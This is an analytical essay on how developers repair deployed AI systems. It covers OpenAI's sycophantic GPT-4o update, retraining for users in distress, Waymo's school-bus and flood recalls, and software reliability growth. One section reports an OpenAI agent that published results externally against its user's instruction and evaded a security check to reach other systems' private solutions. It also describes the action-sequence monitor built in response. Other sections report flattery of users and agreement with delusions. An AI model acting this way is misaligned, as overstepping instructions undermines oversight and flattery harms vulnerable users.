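OpenAI's pre-release offline tests generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that this version, known internally as HH, stood out among the candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back every day. The failure was common enough for an A/B test to detect, but the test missed it because users approved of it.

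OpenAI's own testers were the first to notice a problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off and set up a chat channel to discuss its flattery. OpenAI says, more mildly, that some testers found the model slightly off but nobody explicitly flagged flattery during hands-on testing. In both accounts, OpenAI had no release test for flattery and based its decision on the user results. A suitable method existed, since its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

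OpenAI had partly anticipated the failure. Its staff had discussed the risk of flattery, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. But the company admitted it had not planned for the number of people seeking deeply personal advice, where too much agreement can do serious harm. Some employees had worried about this years earlier, when people became attached to Replika, a companion app that ran on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm had been foreseen.

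Users began complaining at once. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt and then returned users to an earlier version of the model. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and would revise its training.

Returning to an earlier version fixed less than it appeared to. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also too flattering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained about "the last couple of" updates. Going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced but published no measurement of flattery in either version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

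OpenAI also promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. These changes would help catch another flattering update, but not necessarily a different problem that users also liked.

### Retraining for users in distress

OpenAI recognised the flattery in a weekend but took months to respond to the rarer and more serious problem of users in distress. In March 2025, Altman and other executives began to receive puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. The company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

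Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. In August, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, which then acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. The cases don't establish how far ChatGPT caused each crisis.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model that month, was less likely to agree with delusions. On 3 October, OpenAI released an update meant to help GPT-5 recognise and respond to distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the work, which began with written guides called taxonomies. These set out what a sensitive conversation looks like and which answers are good or bad.

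More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners wrote ideal answers, rated the model's answers or advised on the approach. OpenAI then trained the model further, but did not say how much of this training was supervised fine-tuning and how much was reinforcement learning. The company also made crisis hotlines easier to reach, routed some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks.

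These conversations are rare, but they affect many people. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, about 560,000 a week might show signs of psychosis or mania. About 1.2 million might show signs of suicidal planning, and a similar number might show signs of emotional dependence. The groups overlap.

The estimates are uncertain because the cases are rare. OpenAI says about one in 10,000 messages shows signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 90 percent of these and wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of other messages, then in a million messages it would find 90 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Only about 8 percent of the flagged messages would be real cases. A small change in the false alarm rate would greatly change the apparent number of cases.

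### Three measures of the October update

OpenAI's main claim, an estimate from real traffic, is that answers falling short of its guidelines became 65 to 80 percent less common. The company also reported scores on difficult test conversations and ratings by clinicians, which measure something different.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
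| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Reduction in poor answers, real traffic | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Good answers on hard tests, August GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good answers on hard tests, October GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Reduction in poor answers compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The estimate from real traffic comes closest to what users experience, but OpenAI published the reductions without the underlying rates. A 65 percent reduction could mean a fall from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, or from 1 percent to 0.35 percent. For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI credits added safeguards as well as the new model, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of retraining.

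The hard tests show the largest improvements, partly because OpenAI chose cases that its existing models had not handled well, which lowers the old model's score. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10 percent of prompts, independently. On a test containing only the old model's failures, the old model would score zero and the new one 90 percent, although neither is better.

Stanford researchers observed a similar effect when they reran harmful conversations, most of which GPT-4o had produced. GPT-4o behaved considerably better the second time. The researchers expected this because they had selected the conversations for being harmful, although the reruns also lacked the original chats' memory and hidden instructions. This selection effect probably doesn't explain all of the rise from 27 to 92 percent, but it makes the gain look larger than it would on newly collected cases.

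Clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found the smallest reductions. They compared the update with GPT-4o, while the hard tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5, so the two results can't be combined. The clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. A reward signal or automated grader that follows one clinician's judgement would therefore often conflict with another's.

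OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives some evidence about side effects. The October model did better than the August one in 12 of 13 categories of forbidden content, including several that have little to do with distress. The score for sexual exploitation, for example, rose from 78.5 to 91.0 percent. The fix may have generalised, but OpenAI doesn't say what else it trained the model on. The score for extremism fell from 93.3 to 92.5 percent. On a test of factual questions, accuracy fell from 46 to 44 percent and the rate of invented answers rose from 49 to 52 percent.

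### What outsiders could check

Outside researchers can't verify the 65 to 80 percent figure without access to ChatGPT's traffic. They can test the model, but most of their tests compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, not the October version of GPT-5 with the August one.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion*, by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), is one of the more careful comparisons of GPT-4o and GPT-5. They had another language model play a trusting user who was drawn to conspiracy theories or showed early signs of mania. Research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand, because the programmers' interface can behave differently from the public one. In 14 conversations with each model, GPT-5 behaved badly about a third as much as GPT-4o. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one flattering remark per turn and seldom contradicted the user.

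Kirgis and colleagues also compared their early October tests of GPT-5 through the API with results from mid-August. In August, bad behaviour outweighed good by about ten to one. By October the balance had reversed, although the model's name was the same, so a test of a named model can evidently go out of date within weeks. The timing would fit the 3 October update, but the researchers don't make that connection.

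Other tests also found both progress and gaps. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a Stanford team working with Common Sense Media, a child safety group, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2025 study of 2,160 simulated crises, GPT-5's replies improved matters 76.4 percent of the time when distress was at an early stage and 93.0 percent of the time when it was severe. According to eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* (2025), British psychologists found that the free version of ChatGPT still sometimes gave dangerous advice.

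A model that is better at recognizing a crisis doesn't necessarily give better advice. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) scored GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-5-mini on a ten-point scale. In mental health scenarios, GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o on crisis detection (8.95 versus 8.03) but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28 versus 9.79). In a scenario about panic attacks, its safety score was two points lower. The two models differ in more than their training for distress, so these results don't measure the effect of the October update, but they do show that comparing models on a single score can be misleading.

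Progress may not have been steady either. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 12 percent of prompts about self-harm and suicide, GPT-5.1 to 44 percent and GPT-5.2 to 29 percent. Ash, a mental health chatbot whose developer appears to have carried out the research, performed far better than these models. The comparison with Ash therefore calls for caution, but the developer had less to gain from making one GPT version look worse than another.

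Commercial pressure could make such repairs harder to maintain. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than its predecessor. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily users by 5 percent by year's end. A developer that retrains for both safety and daily use has to decide how much weight to give each, as OpenAI had to do with the thumbs-up signal.

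### Why retraining alone was not enough

A model can respond only to what is in front of it. If $x$ is the text it receives and $h$ is an earlier conversation that $x$ does not include, then for any two histories $h_1$ and $h_2$,

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, h_1) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x, h_2) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose one person asks ChatGPT about a medicine's effects for a school project, and another asks the same question a day after telling ChatGPT that they want to die. If each starts a new conversation and the earlier one isn't carried over, retraining can make the model answer both or refuse both, but no setting of the weights $\theta$ can make it more careful with only the second person.

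OpenAI addressed this in May 2026 with safety summaries, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). A separate model, trained for safety reasoning, writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT receives them in later conversations only when they are relevant to a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time. The notes add the missing history to $x$. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use them, since a model that receives a warning may still not act on it.

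Within a single long conversation, the model often already has the relevant history, and the difficulty is connecting it with a later request. In OpenAI's internal tests of such conversations, safe responses improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model at the time, were 39 and 52 percent respectively. OpenAI gives no starting scores, so the number of remaining failures is again unclear. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may contain mistakes about vulnerable people.

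Long histories can also weaken good behaviour directly. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) gave five models the same escalating delusional conversation at three lengths, and three of the models, including GPT-4o, responded dangerously. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that the later GPT-5.2 did much better in this study. But the Stanford researchers found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour when they gave it more of the earlier conversation.

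OpenAI therefore began to test its models with simulated users who react to the model's answers over long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a new ChatGPT model, did significantly worse on self-harm in these tests than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant. Its error rate on difficult factual questions was about 60 percent lower. OpenAI released the model despite the self-harm result, noting that experiments with real users had shown no increase in bad answers about self-harm, and said it would investigate why the simulations and the experiments disagreed.

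The simulated users may be unrealistic, in which case the regression might matter little in practice. Or the online experiments may have been too small to detect a change in such rare conversations. OpenAI had also relied on favourable user data over a contrary warning in April 2025, but this time it measured the problem before release and disclosed it.

OpenAI says its newer models follow its policies in about 99 percent of responses in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends. At the 99 percent rate, if failures were independent, a conversation with 20 responses would have an 18 percent chance of containing at least one that violates the policies. The simulations are deliberately difficult, so this is not an estimate of the risk to an ordinary user.

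Testing has also broadened beyond emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a set of tests developed with more than 80 mental health experts. It acknowledges that most earlier evaluations focused on crises. That left a gap in what developers knew about ordinary conversations, such as ones about stress or a difficult relationship.

Measures outside the model have also had problems. OpenAI lets adults name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT can alert, but Chatterjee (2026) reports in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that somebody in crisis might struggle to set it up. In October 2026, Common Sense Media published a test of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched in August. Mint's *Is OpenAI’s ‘ChatGPT For Teens’ Unsafe?* reports that the group tried more than 4,000 prompts and found that no parental alert arrived within an hour, even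 after explicit disclosures of a crisis. Referrals to crisis hotlines had become less common since the launch. OpenAI's own tests of the underlying models for teenage users had shown strong performance in August.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

OpenAI's third case concerns an AI agent that could work by itself for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes the agent's use by a limited group of staff. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, so its persistence was valuable. But when it ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models had usually stopped.

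In one incident, the model published its work outside the company although its user had told it to share the results only internally. In another, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and evaded a security check that had blocked it. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not covered this behaviour. The company noticed it while monitoring the model's use and suspended access.

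In the first incident, the public benchmark the model was working on asked participants to post their results openly, which conflicted with the user's instructions. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. Less persistent models had given up when they met the same restriction, which may have concealed their willingness to do the same thing. As models become more capable, a previously harmless tendency can cause failures that no earlier test would have recorded.

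OpenAI's repair combined training with monitoring and restrictions:

| Measure | Kind of repair | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending access, then restoring it to a limited group | Restriction | No serious evasion in the several weeks after access resumed |
| Tests based on the incidents | Testing | Better results on these tests went with safer behaviour in use, with no figures |
| Training the model to remember instructions during long tasks | Retraining | The model stayed within its instructions for longer, with no figures |
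| A monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work | Monitoring | Caught "considerably more" unwanted actions when OpenAI replayed earlier situations |
| Better ways for users to inspect the work and step in | Supervision | None |

Only one of the five measures changed the model's weights, and OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from it. The replay tested the monitoring system. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that a model doesn't always repeat an earlier mistake, which weakens the test. The Stanford researchers noticed the same problem in their reruns. The monitor missed some unwanted actions, all of which OpenAI judged minor.

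OpenAI found that each step an agent took could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved. Checking actions individually can't catch this, so monitoring has to consider all the steps together. Safety summaries meet a similar need by supplying context from earlier conversations that a single message lacks. Retraining addressed a different part of the problem, the model's tendency to lose track of its instructions as a task went on.

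The absence of serious incidents after access resumed is encouraging but hard to interpret. If a failure doesn't occur in $n$ independent sessions, its true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95 percent confidence. That limit is 1 in 100 after 300 sessions and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. OpenAI doesn't give the number of sessions, and the count wouldn't include failures that the monitor missed.

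### Incidents without a failure rate

These cases came to light in different ways, which affected how soon OpenAI could respond. The flattery was obvious to millions of people and became a public joke within two days. The harm to people in distress was scattered across private conversations, many with users who welcomed the answers, and became visible only after worried relatives, journalists and lawyers drew attention to it. OpenAI caught the agent's behaviour early because it had given the model to only a few people and was monitoring their use of it. Failures that are rare, private and unmonitored are the least likely to appear in case reports.

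The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures. Reporters found nearly 50 mental health crises among hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users. There may have been many more, and ChatGPT may have contributed little to some of those they found. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* looked for cases in one American medical system's records and found a figure of 0.013 percent, which it describes as converging with OpenAI's estimates. But the study counted patients with a recorded diagnosis, while OpenAI counted users and messages with possible symptoms, so the similarity could easily be a coincidence.

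OpenAI didn't publish the counts needed to estimate the unseen failure rate in any of the three cases. Its reports show that serious failures got past its tests and give some evidence that later versions handled the known failures better. They can't show whether a few failures or thousands remain undiscovered.

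## Case reports from driverless cars: Waymo, school buses and flooded roads

People outside the company can record a driverless car's mistakes because they happen on public roads, whereas conversations with ChatGPT are private. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. When some of its cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, the school district already had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district could therefore check whether the failures continued after Waymo said it had fixed them.

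A school bus flashes red lights and swings out a sign called a stop arm while children get on or off. Every state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on an undivided two-lane road (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*), but the rules for wider roads vary.

### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station aired a video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry on 17 October. The inquiry covers an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

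The car had come out of a side street to the right of the bus. It crossed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and turned left past the stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Waymo said the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from that angle, as reported in CNA's *US probes Alphabet unit Waymo robotaxis over school bus safety*. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, partly because Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week.

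Waymo's engineers then found a different problem, which the company describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A version released on 20 August, and widely installed by mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. Earlier versions had the same instruction to keep clear but did not cause this behaviour, so the fault was a regression in which the change to prediction made the existing instruction harmful.

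Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. On 30 October, the company decided to release a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and it installed the fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping clear over waiting for the bus. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

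This diagnosis probably covers only part of the problem. Atlanta's schools had reported six violations since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so the earliest happened before the August release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, while the Atlanta and Austin districts had together recorded 25 violations by 20 November. Some of those violations may not have led to a citation. But a car that can't see the lights has a different problem from one that stops for them and leaves too early. "Passing a stopped school bus" therefore seems to cover several types of failure that look the same, and fixing one would not fix the others.

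### Violations after the fix

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo that it had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five of them came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because some cars didn't receive them until 17 November.

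Violations after Waymo's November updates are harder to explain. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, believed the updates made the cars better than human drivers in this area. The district told CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) that Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. The district's total had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News, and Blad reports that Atlanta's had risen to nine by the end of the month.

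The fix may still have helped. Austin had averaged 1.5 violations a week before its November letter, and recorded about five more in the next eight weeks. If violations occur independently and $\mu$ is the number expected at the old rate, the chance of seeing five or fewer is

$$P(X\le 5)=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-\mu}\mu^k}{k!}$$

If buses ran for all eight weeks, $\mu$ would be 12 and the chance about 2 percent, which would be fairly good evidence of an improvement. If school holidays took up three of those weeks, $\mu$ would be 7.5 and the chance 24 percent. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed, so we can't tell from the count how much the fix achieved.

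On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, says that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query could lead to a demand for a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on an unsigned blog that quotes the filing, reports that NHTSA marked the total number of incidents confidential.

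Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix could be as long as a year. If there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the 50 weeks after it, most would have happened after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than three quarters. Closer scrutiny may also have led to more incidents being reported. But Waymo had presented the update as a remedy, and incidents after 17 November can't be attributed to cars that hadn't yet received it.

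Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. If that is right, its later changes probably worked much better than the first one. Assuming buses ran for about 20 weeks between then and the query, the chance of receiving no citations would be about 1 in 500 million if Waymo had still averaged one a week. By the rule used earlier for OpenAI's agent, zero citations in 20 weeks would put the true rate below about 0.15 a week with 95 percent confidence, a tenth of Austin's earlier average.

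However, a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and the first event Waymo found did not lead to one. The company also hasn't explained what it changed. Still, if the failure disappeared after several rounds of fixes, that would suggest it came in a limited number of types. That would be a better result than in Go, where new opponents kept finding weaknesses.

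### The car that stopped and asked

At least one of the later violations had little to do with the fault the recall covered. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't enforce rules, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside approached a school bus that was picking up children on the opposite side of a five-lane road in Austin. The weather was clear, the bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the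 worker answered. Nobody crashed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The driving model stopped, as the law required, and referred the uncertain case to a remote worker, whose wrong answer was at least partly to blame. Training the model on more pictures of stopped buses wouldn't correct that worker's answer. Waymo could give its remote staff better training or clearer video, or require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus. It could also make the car wait whenever it detects an extended stop arm, whatever the remote worker says.

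The model was also partly at fault, because it needed help to recognise flashing lights and two stop signs in broad daylight. Retraining could make it need such help less often. But a developer has to know how an incident happened before choosing a repair, and a log entry that recorded only "passed stopped school bus" would not distinguish this case from the fault Waymo fixed in November. If a developer used remote workers' answers to label its training data, the wrong answer in this case would also train the model to treat the bus's signals as off.

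### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, another empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Four days later, Waymo decided to recall its whole driverless fleet, and it described the problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

| | School buses | Flooded roads |
|---|---|---|
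| Vehicles recalled | 3,067 | 3,791 |
| Software affected | Releases from August to November 2025 | Software in use from March 2022 to April 2026 |
| What the car did | Stopped or slowed for the bus, then drove on too early | Detected the water and slowed, but did not stop |
| First repair | New software, fully installed eight weeks after the first known event | Limits on where and when cars could drive, imposed the same day |

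The recall covers software going back four years, so the flood failure was apparently not a regression. The car had detected the water but didn't take the right action, much as chat assistants have learned that a car wash requires a car and still recommend walking.

Waymo's interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, without changing how the cars drove. Such restrictions work only if the company can predict where the hazard will be. A burst water main on a dry day could flood a road that the weather controls had left open. When Waymo filed the recall in May, it was still developing the final remedy.

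Waymo had refused a similar restriction in Austin, where the school district had asked it to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the software worked. This would have suspended service for about eight hours a day, but it would have prevented violations during school runs whatever their cause, including a remote worker's mistake.

In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they might enter and drive in freeway construction zones (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). Three recalls for separate problems in about six months show that Waymo was still discovering serious types of failure after more than 100 million miles of driving. The cars were not necessarily becoming less safe, since a company that drives more will also discover more failures.

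### Whether Waymo retrained anything

Waymo doesn't say in either the school-bus or the flood filing whether it changed any model's weights. The school-bus fault arose from a new method of predicting other road users' behaviour. Developers often train such predictors on driving data, but Waymo's description would also fit a change to hand-written code. Waymo's fix changed whether keeping clear or staying put took priority. Engineers could have done this by editing a rule, or by changing a reward signal and retraining the model.

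These two repairs would generalise differently. A hand-written rule would apply whenever the car recognised the bus's signals. The effect of retraining would depend both on that recognition and on what the model had learned from the examples, and retraining might also change how the car behaved around other vehicles. The November release included other improvements around school buses, so outsiders couldn't isolate the effect of the main fix even with a full list of incidents. The case is good evidence that repairs to a deployed AI system can be incomplete, but it can't show how well retraining works.

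### Collecting and simulating rare scenes

A developer that wants to retrain a driving model needs examples of the rare scene, and the easiest place to get them is the fleet's own logs. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school-bus fault while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing extended stop arms. A developer could automatically search the logs for every time a car stopped near a school bus and moved off before the stop arm retracted.

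Such a search depends on what the car recognised at the time. If the lights and stop sign weren't visible to the car, as Waymo said of the Atlanta incident, the log may not show a stopped school bus. Cameras on the bus don't depend on what the car could see, so the district's recordings are useful for finding training cases as well as for checking the fix.

Developers can also stage a rare scene to collect data. In early December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and tested them for four hours. In a statement to The Independent (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*), the company called this a collaborative data collection covering "various light patterns and conditions". Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, said two or three more violations followed.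 Waymo was still reviewing the data and may not yet have used them in a release, so these violations don't show that the data were useless.

Simulation produces many more variations. A developer rebuilds a recorded scene in software, then changes details such as the type of bus, the light, the car's angle of approach and the surrounding traffic. With seven types of bus and ten settings for each of the other three details, there would be 7,000 scenes, and the model could practise in all of them without endangering a child.

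But a simulator varies only what its designers thought to vary. If they assumed that remote workers always answer correctly, it would never reproduce the failure of 12 January. If unusual road situations have a heavy tail, as Koopman suspects, even thousands of variations on known scenes will miss many others. Developers also need to check simulated results on real roads, since a model may learn habits that work only with simulated traffic.

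### A good safety record alongside a persistent failure

Waymo says its cars have 91 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR reports that independent analyses by the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers.

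The school-bus violations are consistent with this record. Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault, so the violations don't appear in the crash figures. Even one collision would barely change those figures. If human drivers would have injured pedestrians in 100 crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars did so in eight, one more such crash beside a school bus would reduce the improvement from 92 to 91 percent. A company that watched only this average could miss a failure that parents and regulators consider intolerable.

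A fairer measure of the school-bus problem would compare violations with the number of stopped buses the cars met. Peña said in January 2026 that Waymo's cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did better than human drivers. If they met 3,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passed three, they would be right 99.9 percent of the time. But Peña didn't say how many of the encounters involved a bus with its stop arm out, the only kind that tests whether the cars stop when they should.

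People also break this law often. Blad cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year in the United States, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 a year. About 98 percent of the drivers cited in Austin are not cited again, according to FOX 7 Austin, whereas Waymo was cited repeatedly. This comparison puts Waymo at a disadvantage because it sets a whole fleet against individual drivers, who each meet far fewer buses. But it also reflects a real difference, because Waymo's cars share their software. One fault can recur throughout the fleet until the company corrects it, and a successful correction reaches every car.

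In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus. With those counts and the dates of the violations, outsiders could calculate the failure rate before and after the fix. The public has only Peña's figure of "thousands", and NHTSA keeps the incident total confidential.

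## What the need for retraining shows about reliability

Developers keep repairing models after release, and people disagree about what this shows. Some take it as a sign that the models don't understand what they are doing. Others reply that all complex software needs repairs, or that certain failures show up only in use. Advocates of models that learn from experience blame freezing the weights between versions. Several of these explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what the next fix will achieve.

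### Whether repeated fixes show a lack of understanding

Marcus argues that neural networks generalise by similarity, which would explain why the fixes never seem to end. If each correction helps only with inputs that resemble the training examples, the developer has to correct every unusual case separately. But a long series of fixes doesn't prove that networks generalise this way. The concentrated system in the theoretical example needed about 100 fixes and then rarely failed. People don't expect conventional programs to understand anything, and those programs also need many repairs.

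Testing related cases after a fix gives better evidence, but the results are mixed. KataGo was still vulnerable to new ring attacks after nine rounds of training, while OpenAI's training against covert actions carried over to very different tests. A model may generalise well in one area and badly in another, so an overall judgement of its understanding is little help in predicting the next failure.

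How a model fails can be more informative than how many repairs it needs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably agents carry out tasks. Most coped well with broken tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An agent should respond the same way whether a customer writes "cancel my subscription" or "end my plan". This sensitivity to wording is better evidence for Marcus's view than any count of updates, although the newest models handled rewording modestly better.

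### How ordinary software improves as engineers debug it

Engineers have long tested systems, fixed the faults that appeared and tested again. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) describes this cycle, which includes a check that the fixes haven't introduced new kinds of failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control program, with both times in the same units:

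| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated average time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 |

Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear early. The remaining ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

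Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, put an upper limit on the failure rate $\lambda_t$ that engineers should expect after a program has run for a time $t$:

$$\lambda_t \le \frac{N}{et}$$

Here $N$ is the number of faults at the start and $e$ is about 2.718. The limit follows from the formula for the unseen failure rate. In that formula, a fault adds the most, $1/(et)$, if it occurs about once in the time $t$, so $N$ faults can add at most $N/(et)$.

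If we measure $t$ in uses, a program that starts with 100 faults should fail at most 37 times per million uses after its first million. With a million faults, the limit is 37 failures per 100 uses, which is too high to be useful. For the last row of the table, the formula suggests that the program started with at least roughly 190 faults, about 60 more than had appeared.

In an experiment reported in *Software reliability*, the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a nearly straight line as programmers corrected errors, so each correction removed a roughly constant share of the remaining failure rate. If that share were 20 percent, ten corrections would cut the rate by 89 percent, whereas 1,000 corrections to the scattered system cut its failure rate by only 0.1 percent. OpenAI and Waymo haven't published the failure counts that would show which pattern their products follow.

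The need for repairs is therefore normal, but repairing an AI model may not work as well as debugging a program. A programmer can often find the faulty line and work out what else depends on it, while retraining changes weights that all of a model's answers share. The evidence on conventional software is also limited. The post *good enough* on Shape of Code, a software research blog, argues that there is too little data to show that any one of the many proposed reliability models predicts better than the others.

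### Failures that appear only in use, and who pays for finding them

After withdrawing an update that made its model flatter users in 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems. This is hard to dispute for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a million conversations, 10,000 test conversations have a 1 percent chance of including it, but a product with 10 million daily conversations will produce about ten cases a day. Developers also can't write tests for uses they haven't thought of.

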